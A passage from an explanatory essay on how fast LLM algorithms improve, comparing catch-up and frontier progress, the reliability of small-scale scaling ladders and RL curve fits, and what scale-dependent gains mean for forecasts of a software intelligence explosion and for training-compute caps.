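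The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward levels with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Scher calls this catch-up progress, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute a follower needs to reproduce what someone else has already achieved. Frontier progress is the extent to which better algorithms help a leading developer reach new levels of performance. Frontier progress is harder to measure because the comparison requires an old method at a compute scale where nobody has trained it, so researchers have to estimate the result from a scaling law.

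Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier can differ greatly when gains depend on scale. For example, a hypothetical method Q has an advantage over its reference that grows with compute. At a loss of 5.2, Q needs 10^17 FLOP and the reference needs 10^18. The compute needed to reach that loss therefore falls tenfold when Q appears, then stays the same. Among the largest models, Q's gain rises to 100-fold and then 1,000-fold as training compute grows. Growth in training compute can thus make progress at the frontier look steady, but the compute needed for a fixed loss keeps falling only if the models change further.

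That change may not help at the frontier, however. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but the developer of the world's largest model has no larger model to imitate.

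Scher includes distillation because followers can use existing models. Followers also benefit from published methods and from knowing that a result is possible. These advantages help explain why catch-up might be faster than progress at the frontier.

Other features of the method can inflate the rate. The compute needed to reach an index level of 45 appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year, because the first model at that level, xAI's Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth as much. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. A similar problem affects the four lowest levels, from 5 to 20. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach any of them, although much weaker models had probably reached the lower ones earlier. The reference for those levels therefore used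 more compute than they required.

A commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both of which seemed to make up for inefficient methods with extra compute, were responsible for the results. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still objected that newer models may be better adapted to the benchmarks, and that many of them generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such models shift some compute from training to use, which a measure based on training compute leaves out.

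Scher gives the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to 40-fold progress a year. But the newer model costs a similar amount per token and uses many more tokens per answer, so it is more expensive to run. Like Scher's other estimates, this one includes very little of the compute used after the main stage of training.

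### A best guess of tenfold a year

In February 2026, Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI and guessed that progress was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He described the evidence as shoddy but thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that several methods all indicated fast progress. He also cited a comparison that doesn't require a large dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with similar training compute, which he calculated was equivalent to 2- to 5-fold progress a year.

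Ho saw a problem with his own guess of ten-fold progress a year. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2, so its methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He suggested that the gain might come from better data, including text written by other models, or from a few changes whose value has grown with compute, but he wasn't sure that either could explain a gain that large.

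Agreement between headline figures is also weaker support than it looks, because the figures can measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 study's estimate for training compute at a fixed loss. The second is a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures how fast the price of using a model falls at a given level of benchmark performance. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and using only open models to reduce the effect of competition on prices. Training compute and the price of an answer can move in opposite directions, as they did for the two Qwen models, so there is no reason to expect the same rate for both.

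### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold total gain by combining individual improvements. At small scale, their experiments gave a 7.9-fold gain for the full change from LSTM to modern Transformer. They took rough factors from earlier work of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers. Multiplied together, the four factors give 75.8, about 290 times less than the total.

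At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their extrapolated curves give a much larger total:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 |
| Other components and mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that progress would have been modest without larger compute budgets, perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain they expect from a decade of better hardware. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

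Data and tokenizers could explain most of that gap. The small-scale total includes them, but the 3,360 doesn't, because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates too uncertain. Multiplying it by the same factors of 3 and 1.6 gives about 16,000, which leaves a gap of only 1.4. The factor for data may not apply here, though. It comes from benchmark scores, while the 22,000 comes from loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, and better web text may not improve both by the same amount.

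Longer contexts could also help explain the missing factor of 6.5. Ho and colleagues made a rough estimate that the yearly fall in loss from longer contexts could be 10% to 60% as large as the fall from algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, the missing factor is 19% of the 22,000-fold total, which is within that range. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't detect this benefit because their experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens. They also mention a long tail of small innovations that they didn't test, and possible error in the scaling exponents, to which their total is very sensitive.

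The gap also depends on the compute budget chosen for the comparison. The 2024 model gives 22,000 at every budget, but the reconstruction grows with compute. By the published exponents, the reconstruction would be about 600 at 6 × 10^19 FLOP, near the middle of the range that most of the 2024 study's models used, leaving a gap of almost 40-fold. The gap would close at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, where the reconstruction reaches 22,000. At 10^25 FLOP, which Ho and colleagues took as the budget of the leading models of the time, the reconstruction would be about 30,000. Gundlach and colleagues used the trend for notable models, whose budgets are much smaller than those of the largest models.

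The two totals cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues compare yearly gains of 2.1-fold and 2.83-fold, but the 2.1 comes from spreading a total of 3,360-fold over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000-fold total covers only the nine years from 2014. Spread over nine years, the totals give yearly gains of 2.5-fold and 3.0-fold. If the compute requirement had kept halving every eight months for all eleven years, the total would be about 93,000-fold, or 28 times the 3,360-fold total.

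Even so, a factor of 6.5 is small compared with the uncertainty in the 22,000 figure. That figure assumes a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. The 8.4 months from the first version's preferred variant gives about 7,400, only 2.2 times the reconstruction. The interval around the 8.4-month estimate, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to totals from about 190 to 17 million. The reconstruction is well inside that range, as are totals ten times smaller or a thousand times larger.

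## Choosing methods from small runs: how far the results carry

Because a company can't train its next flagship model twice to find out whether a new optimizer or architecture helps, it tests the change on small models and predicts the effect at full size. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated in much the same way when they reconstructed past progress.

### The scaling ladder

A scaling ladder is a series of models trained with the same recipe on increasing compute budgets. The recipe sets how width, depth, amount of training text and learning rate change with the budget, so each model is a smaller version of the one the developer might eventually build. To test a change, the developer trains one ladder with it and one without it, fits a scaling law to each, and extends both curves to the target budget.

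A ladder of training runs takes little more compute than its largest run alone. Five budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP total about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/70,000 of a single 10^25 FLOP run. Tuning can take far more compute than the ladder, because a developer may train dozens of models to find good settings for one size.

Researchers have a good record of predicting the loss of a single recipe. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes forecasting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Loss changes so slowly with compute that even a rough estimate of the slope can give a close prediction.

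To choose between two recipes, a developer has to predict the gap between their curves, which is much harder than predicting either curve alone. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 warning from DeepMind's Gopher team that techniques that help small models can stop helping larger ones. This has happened with some optimizers and text filters.

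### How an error in the slope grows

Suppose a developer measures a gain of f(C₀) at the top of the ladder and finds that it grows as compute to the power g. The forecast at a larger budget C is

f(C) = f(C₀) · (C/C₀)^g

If the true power is g + δ, the true gain is (C/C₀)^δ times the forecast. With δ = 0.1 and a target budget a million times larger than C₀, that factor is 10^0.6, or about 4. A method with a forecast gain of 2 could then have a true gain of about 8. If the error has the opposite sign, the true gain is about 0.5, and the new method needs about twice as much compute as the old one.

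An error of 0.1 in g is easy to make because g depends on the ratio of two small scaling exponents. For the change from LSTM to Transformer, with the Transformer's budget fixed, g = α₂/α₁ − 1, where α₁ = 0.067 for the LSTM and α₂ = 0.093 for the Transformer. At these values, a small error in α₁ produces an error about 20 times as large in g, so an error of 0.005 in α₁ is enough. On a ladder that spans one order of magnitude, mismeasuring the LSTM's reducible loss by just over 1% at one end would produce that error in α₁.

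### The 3,360-fold total with a different slope

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023 depends on this kind of extrapolation. In a sensitivity test that kept the curves anchored at 10^16 FLOP, narrowing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% reduced the total to 485-fold, and widening it by 25% raised the total to 35,860-fold.

Changing only the LSTM's exponent in the published fits, by 0.0065 in either direction, gives nearly the same spread. The next table shows the effect at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The last column is the Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM when the Transformer has that budget.

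| LSTM exponent | LSTM loss at 10^17 FLOP | LSTM loss at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0735 | 4.74 | 3.10 | 500 |
| 0.067 (published) | 4.78 | 3.21 | 3,600 |
| 0.0605 | 4.83 | 3.34 | 39,000 |

Any of these three exponents would give an acceptable forecast of the LSTM's loss, since the outer two predictions at the large budget are within 4% of the central one. But the gain varies almost 80-fold across the three. At 10^17 FLOP, near the top of the LSTM experiments, the outer predictions differ from the central one by only about 0.04 in loss, which slightly better or worse learning rates could explain.

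The total roughly halved between versions of the paper, from 6,930 in the first to 3,360 in the main text of the current one. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gives 6,930. The current version's abstract gives no total and says only that the authors can account for most of the gains.

Almost all of that change comes from one step, the gain from the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule, which fell from 725 to 352. The other factors stayed the same. For the new version, Gundlach and colleagues increased the width of the largest LSTM from 256 to 384, which took it from 11.2 to 20.5 million parameters. They also tuned learning rates at 11 widths, whereas in the first version they said they would tune at least four. Either change could have altered the LSTM's fitted exponent, and a shift of about 0.002 is enough to halve the gain.

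The gain at small scale changed much less, from 6.28 in the first version to 5.9 or 7.9 in the current one, depending on the method. The share of the total that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes hardly moved, from 89% to 88% on a logarithmic scale. So the revision changed the number people are most likely to quote but left the main argument intact.

In his essay for Epoch AI, which uses the earlier figures, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and adds that scale dependence might itself vary with the range of compute. The sensitivity test can't address the second objection, because it changes the slope but still assumes a straight line. If the LSTM's curve bends between 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, even a perfect measurement of its slope in the small runs would give the wrong gain.

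### Growing a model during training

Chen and colleagues, at New York University and the company Q Labs, used much larger ladders to look for changes that steepen the Transformer's scaling curve. Their main candidate is model growth, which adds layers partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so much of a deep model's early compute may go to layers it can't yet use.

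Each model has an opening group of layers, a core and a closing group. In the most successful design, training begins with two cores in sequence. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, the program copies both, and the four cores then learn separately. A second change, the boundary operator, rescales the numbers that pass from one group to the next and adds back the output of the opening layers, so that later layers keep a strong influence on the prediction.

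Before comparing slopes, Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. For each one, they chose basic settings on runs of a billion tokens, found the best ratio of tokens to parameters at five budgets, and fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate for larger models. For the growing designs, they also tuned when to add layers. The best ratio was 5 tokens per parameter for the plain Transformer and 7 to 8 for the growing designs.

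They then trained ladders from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. To fit the exponents, they used the irreducible loss estimated from the plain Transformer's ladder for every design. The gains below don't depend on those fits, because the researchers obtained them by interpolating between neighbouring models. The budgets in the table are the plain Transformer's, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

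| Change to the plain Transformer | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Increase per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | 1.08 | 1.08 | None |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | 6% |
| More layers and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 | 6% |
| More layers, boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | 9% |

For comparison, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by about 90% with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget. These changes are far weaker, but the evidence that their value grows with scale is more direct, because it comes from gains at both ends of a hundredfold range. This evidence also counts against the view that architecture only ever shifts the curve by a constant factor.

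To test the extrapolation, Chen and colleagues refitted both ladders on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text. They then trained a growing model with a final size of 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit. The loss was 0.03 below the forecast, a good result for a single recipe.

The gap is less certain. The fitted curves give a gain of 1.8 at this budget, but the plain Transformer's curve is extrapolated that far. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the Modern Transformer, a loss difference of 0.03 at this budget is worth about 1.4 times the compute. The gain would therefore be about 2.5 if a plain Transformer had landed exactly on its own forecast, and close to 1.8 if it had beaten that forecast by 0.03, as the Modern Transformer did.

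Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, up from 1.6 on the same text at 10^20. Over those five orders of magnitude, an error of up to 0.02 either way in the gain's exponent could put the true gain anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. If the exponent were 0.045 too high, the gain wouldn't grow with compute. The fitted slopes have standard errors below 0.001, but these measure only the scatter around the fitted line and don't include the effect of a poorly chosen setting that does more harm as models grow.

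The same 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the CORE benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison indicative, because the training data differ and the GPT-3 score is an estimate. Their fitted curves for CORE suggest that a plain Transformer trained on the same text would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to match various sizes of GPT-3. If so, most of the 20-fold saving comes from other differences between the 2020 recipe and the new one.

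A constant gain from growth is also compatible with published data, because of how one study fitted its curves. InfiX AI, in *InfiX-V1* (2026), compared mixture-of-experts models that gained layers during training with models that had their final size from the start. The two fitted losses were

2.394 · C^(−0.0597) and 2.426 · C^(−0.0597)

with the growing models first. The gain is (2.426/2.394)^(1/0.0597), or 1.25, which matches the reported saving of about 20% of the compute. It is the same at every budget because the researchers required both curves to have the same exponent. A gain that rose slowly with compute, like the one Chen and colleagues found, would have disappeared into that assumption.

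### Early leaders in reinforcement learning

Developers also use small runs to choose methods for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from scores for its answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on finding out whether such choices carry over to longer runs. They measured the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct, on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so instead of a power law they fitted an S-shaped curve:

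R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after compute C and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (This A isn't the coefficient in the scaling law for loss.) Solving for compute gives the cost of reaching any pass rate below the ceiling:

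C = C_mid · ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B)

If two recipes differ only in C_mid, the gain is the same at every pass rate. A difference in the ceiling has a much larger effect. In an invented example, both recipes start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its midpoint after 5,000.

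| Target pass rate | X needs (GPU-hours) | Y needs (GPU-hours) | Gain of Y over X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,700 | 2,400 | 0.7 |
| 0.45 | 4,300 | 4,700 | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 20,000 | 9,100 | 2.2 |
| 0.515 | 86,000 | 11,300 | 7.6 |
| 0.55 | Never reaches it | 20,800 | Undefined |

A developer who stopped both tests after 2,000 GPU-hours would choose X. Khatri and colleagues found real cases like this. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the fitted ceiling, and the longer setting eventually performed better. Larger batches also performed worse at first but better by the end. Many other choices, such as how to average the training signal across answers, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

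To test whether the curve could predict such reversals, they fitted it to the first part of a run and then continued training. With the eight-billion-parameter model used in most of their comparisons, they fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly forecast the next 8,000. They ran their final recipe, ScaleRL, for 100,000 GPU-hours and forecast the second half from the first. With a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000.

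These forecasts are accurate, but they extend the fitted range by only a factor of two or three, whereas a scaling ladder for pretraining may have to extend it by 100,000. Even a δ of 0.1 produces an error of only 7% when compute doubles. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes aren't meaningful.

It can be hard to tell from the early part of a run whether performance has a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable, and they separated only when training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

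After that point, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The same base model trained on mathematics and some coding problems levelled off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average scores better. Cheng and colleagues also tested abilities outside the training data, which Khatri and colleagues' forecasts didn't cover. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. An early lead is therefore weak evidence about the final ranking, and an early estimate of the ceiling is also weak evidence unless the curve has begun to flatten.

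### Good methods that look useless

Small tests can also lead developers to reject a valuable method. The hypothetical method Q is less efficient than its reference below 10^16 FLOP but a thousand times as efficient at 10^22. A developer who tests it only at 10^15 and keeps only methods that beat the reference will discard it.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute could prevent researchers from discovering better algorithms as well as from benefiting from them. Their main example doesn't show a shortage preventing discovery, though. The Transformer beat the LSTM throughout the range they tested, so a small experiment would have shown its promise but underestimated its advantage.

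Poor tuning may be a more common reason for missing a good method than a lack of scale. When Chen and colleagues gave the boundary operator the plain Transformer's settings, the loss of an eight-layer model rose by only 0.0078, but the improvement in the exponent across the ladder disappeared. They suggest that earlier studies of growth missed the effect because those studies didn't tune each design for compute-optimal scaling. The choice of ladder also matters, since the operator's gain stopped growing with compute when the researchers made the models wider but not deeper.

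Some changes need a long run, rather than a large model, to show their benefit. The *InfiX-V1* experiments enlarged a mixture-of-experts model in two ways during training. Sending each token to more experts lowered the loss at once, but the returns diminished quickly. Adding new experts took longer to help, and the larger additions eventually helped more. A test that ended soon after the change would have undervalued the new experts.

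Even a well-tuned method can look redundant because of the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that computing a model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their early recipe. When they removed this change from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the eight-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the larger mixture-of-experts model did worse. A developer who simplified the recipe based on the smaller model would have dropped a component that helped the larger one.

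Khatri and colleagues chose components by their estimated ceiling where they could, and by speed only when the ceilings were similar. This rule avoids rejecting components that improve slowly at first but reach a higher ceiling, though it requires runs long enough to estimate that ceiling. Their first comparisons took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and the tests of single components in the finished recipe took 16,000.

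## Forecasts that hold compute fixed

Some forecasts estimate how fast AI would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing. The best-known ones describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms. The improved systems then do better research, so progress keeps accelerating on roughly constant hardware. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask readers to imagine a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researchers, all working on AI. Some experts expect such a workforce to make several years of progress in one year. Others expect progress to speed up until something blocks the feedback loop.

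Forecasters extrapolate from past algorithmic progress to predict progress with compute held fixed, but training compute was growing about fourfold a year while that past progress happened. If some of the measured gain came from the growth in compute, it is a poor guide to progress when compute stops growing.

### The returns parameter r

The parameter r, the returns to software research, describes how much efficiency researchers get for their effort. Each doubling of all the research effort to date multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. Most of these forecasts use a standard economic model of innovation:

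dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency (not the coefficient in the scaling law), R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive if ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research effort grows at a steady rate g_R, the two powers must cancel, so λ·g_R = β·g_A. The returns parameter is then

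r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort those chips supply. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(β(r−1)). As efficiency improves, its growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With β = 0.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7% if r is 1.2 and lowers it by 7% if r is 0.8.

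This calculation uses a measured rate of algorithmic progress as g_A. The growth rates are logarithmic, so a threefold yearly gain counts as ln 3, or 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives r = 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, as Anson Ho guesses, the same inputs would give r = 2.1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates of r, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07 (0.92/0.86), with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is based mainly on the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, rather than to train one, because the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support.

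In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. With r this close to 1, a modest error in measured progress can reverse the forecast.

### A year's gain at two budgets

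In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the error with invented numbers. Suppose mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense models at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers discover the method when the largest runs use 10^22 FLOP, and budgets then grow a thousandfold. An analyst who compares the latest models with dense ones will credit the discovery with a fourfold gain. If compute had stayed at 10^22 FLOP, the gain would have been about 1.8-fold, assuming it grows as a power of compute.

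The size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress. In Davidson's main example, which is also hypothetical, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new model with better algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It can compare the two years' algorithms at either compute budget.

| | At the new model's budget | At last year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
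| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the result | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Gain | About 3 (3.3) | 2.5 |

To compare the algorithms at the new budget, the company uses the 2025 scaling curve to find how much compute the old algorithms would need to match the existing 2026 model. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. To compare them at last year's budget, the company has to find out how well the 2026 algorithms perform with only 10^25 FLOP.

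Only the comparison at last year's budget suits a forecast that holds compute fixed. A developer with constant hardware who finds a better algorithm can't also triple the size of the training run, and so doesn't get the extra benefit of a larger run.

Davidson thinks the bias is small because companies probably compare their algorithms with recent ones every few months, not with a method from a decade ago. Last year's algorithms already include the Transformer and every other earlier advance, so the growing value of those advances cancels out in the comparison. The only bias left is the extra value the newest methods get from one year's growth in compute.

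The scaling results for individual methods suggest roughly how large this inflation is. If a method's gain rises by a factor k with each tenfold increase in compute, tripling compute multiplies the measured gain by k^0.48. This inflates the gain by 4% for adding layers during training, where k is 1.09, and by about 12% for a sparse mixture-of-experts design. A change like the one from LSTM to Transformer, where k is 2.4, would inflate the year's gain by about 50%, but such changes are rare.

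In Davidson's example, using last year's budget lowers r by 24%, because ln 2.5 is 24% less than ln 3.3. An r of 2 would still be well above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. The correction is small compared with Tadepalli's interval, but it is more than enough to move an estimate of 1.07 below 1.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish such measurements so that outsiders can assess the chance of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues likewise ask for efficiency estimates at several scales. They also want the training compute of models released since 2024 and a breakdown of research spending, which would help measure g_R.

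### The case for a compute bottleneck

Comparing algorithms at last year's budget corrects the estimated gain from methods that researchers have already found. But researchers might not have found those methods if budgets hadn't grown, in which case even the corrected estimate would be too high for a forecast that holds compute fixed.

Josephson estimated in 2025 that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain came from advances that need a lot of compute to develop and validate. One example is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million on the more powerful H100 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek made up for its shortage of chips with better algorithms, but Josephson notes that the most important of these work best at scale.

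Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though there were fewer runs at the very largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers could use a few years ago.

That reply is better evidence of an advantage for rich companies than of a barrier to an explosion. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing today could still run experiments on hundreds of H100s. It would lose only the chance to test methods that need more compute than the company already has. The more serious constraint is that a million AI researchers would have to share the company's chips, both to run and to do their experiments.

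In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes the problem as a flaw in the forecasting models, which attribute past gains to research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments, and leave out the growth of training runs. As a result, they count gains from larger training runs as the product of research, and their estimates of r are too high. Correcting this would lower r, but Ho's guess of tenfold yearly progress would raise it.

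On balance, Ho came to think an explosion was less likely but didn't rule it out. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%. Automated researchers might discover methods that work far better with existing compute, but Ho wondered why people hadn't already found them. Better data could be an easier route. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thought better data was the more likely explanation.

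Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute for training and experiments, so it can't be used to test this bottleneck directly. Scale dependence could still affect its estimate of how fast AI takes over research tasks. That estimate is based on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, and attributes 46% of the growth to better algorithms. With the other inputs at their central values, this condition would fail only if that share fell to about 13%, which is a much wider margin for error than efficiency growth has.

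### Progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP

Tillman's August 2026 notes for Forethought put the gain over the LSTM at 21,400-fold by 2025 when compute budgets followed their historical path. The same algorithms gave a gain of only 155-fold with the budget held at 10^18 FLOP. These figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. A later version cut the paper's total for 2023 by about half.

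The 155-fold gain is 7.3 doublings and the 21,400-fold gain is 14.4, so progress at constant compute was about half as fast. Tillman counts from 2017, which gives doubling times of about 13 and 7 months. The estimated rate also depends on the starting year. Ho converts a similar total from the same paper into 2.23-fold a year, which implies a period of a little over 12 years. The next table gives r for both periods, using Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 for g_R. Since that figure describes AI companies after late 2022, these values of r are only illustrative.

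| Budget | Total gain | Doubling time over 8 years | r | Doubling time over 12.4 years | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical path to 2025 | 21,400 | 7 months | 1.4 | 10 months | 0.9 |
| Constant 10^18 FLOP | 155 | 13 months | 0.7 | 20 months | 0.5 |

Holding compute constant halves r in both cases, but it moves r across the threshold only if the period starts in 2017.

The current version of the paper gives a similar comparison. Its published exponents imply a gain of about 150-fold at 10^18 FLOP and about 9,000-fold at 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the 2023 budget after two more years of 4.1-fold growth. Progress at constant compute is then about 55% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, instead of 51%.

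Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from one change, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer. Without it, the gain is only about 2.6-fold, or one doubling roughly every six years since 2017. Tadepalli spreads this 2.6-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 to get 0.09 a year, the lowest of four estimates of efficiency growth. Using that estimate alone would make r about 0.1. But the estimate understates progress at constant compute because it excludes all scale-dependent changes, and a developer with a constant budget still benefits from switching to a Transformer.

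### Would research change direction?

A forecast that uses the slower historical rate assumes that future research on constant hardware would resemble past research. Tillman argues that scale dependence weakens this assumption and could move a forecast in either direction. Each level of compute may make a different set of methods useful, so slow progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence about progress at 10^27. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, many methods that don't work today might work. But there might also be fewer useful methods left to find at that scale, so this is a good reason to widen the forecast's uncertainty, but not to raise its central estimate.

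In an extreme model by Cunningham and colleagues, capability is training compute, T, times the smaller of T and A, the quality of algorithms. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², so a 1% rise in compute raises capability by 2%, while better algorithms have no effect. An analyst who measured the effect of compute and assumed the same effect for algorithms, as in the conventional model A × T, would forecast rapid progress with compute fixed, when there would be none.

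They acknowledge that their own rough calibration relies on that assumption. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With r = 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. A generous reading of Anthropic's staff survey gives about 9%. If r at constant compute were 0.5, the required increase would be about 31%.

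Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that favoured large runs because compute was growing. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had little reason to develop algorithms for runs too large to carry out, and no way to test them. Economists call this directed technical change. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of the runs they could carry out, as academic groups already do to some extent.

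The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. Such a large gain on a small, fixed target gives this idea some support. AI agents have had less success with such work. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup, but their returns fell much more slowly.

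### Caps on training compute

A legal cap on training compute creates similar conditions, because developers can adopt better algorithms each year but can't use more compute. The proposed international agreement discussed by Forethought would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also want to restrict algorithmic research because, they reason, if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, more capable models will fit under the cap every year.

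Algorithmic progress weakens the cap at the rate that applies at 10^24 FLOP, which may be slower than the rate measured as budgets grow. The next table shows how much the rate affects effective compute, measured relative to the algorithms in use when the cap takes effect.

| Yearly gain at the cap | Effective compute of a 10^24 FLOP run after five years | Years until the gain reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
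| 3 (the drafters' figure) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 2.5 (Davidson's invented figure) | 9.8 × 10^25 | 5.0 |
| 1.7 (half the drafters' logarithmic rate) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.4 |

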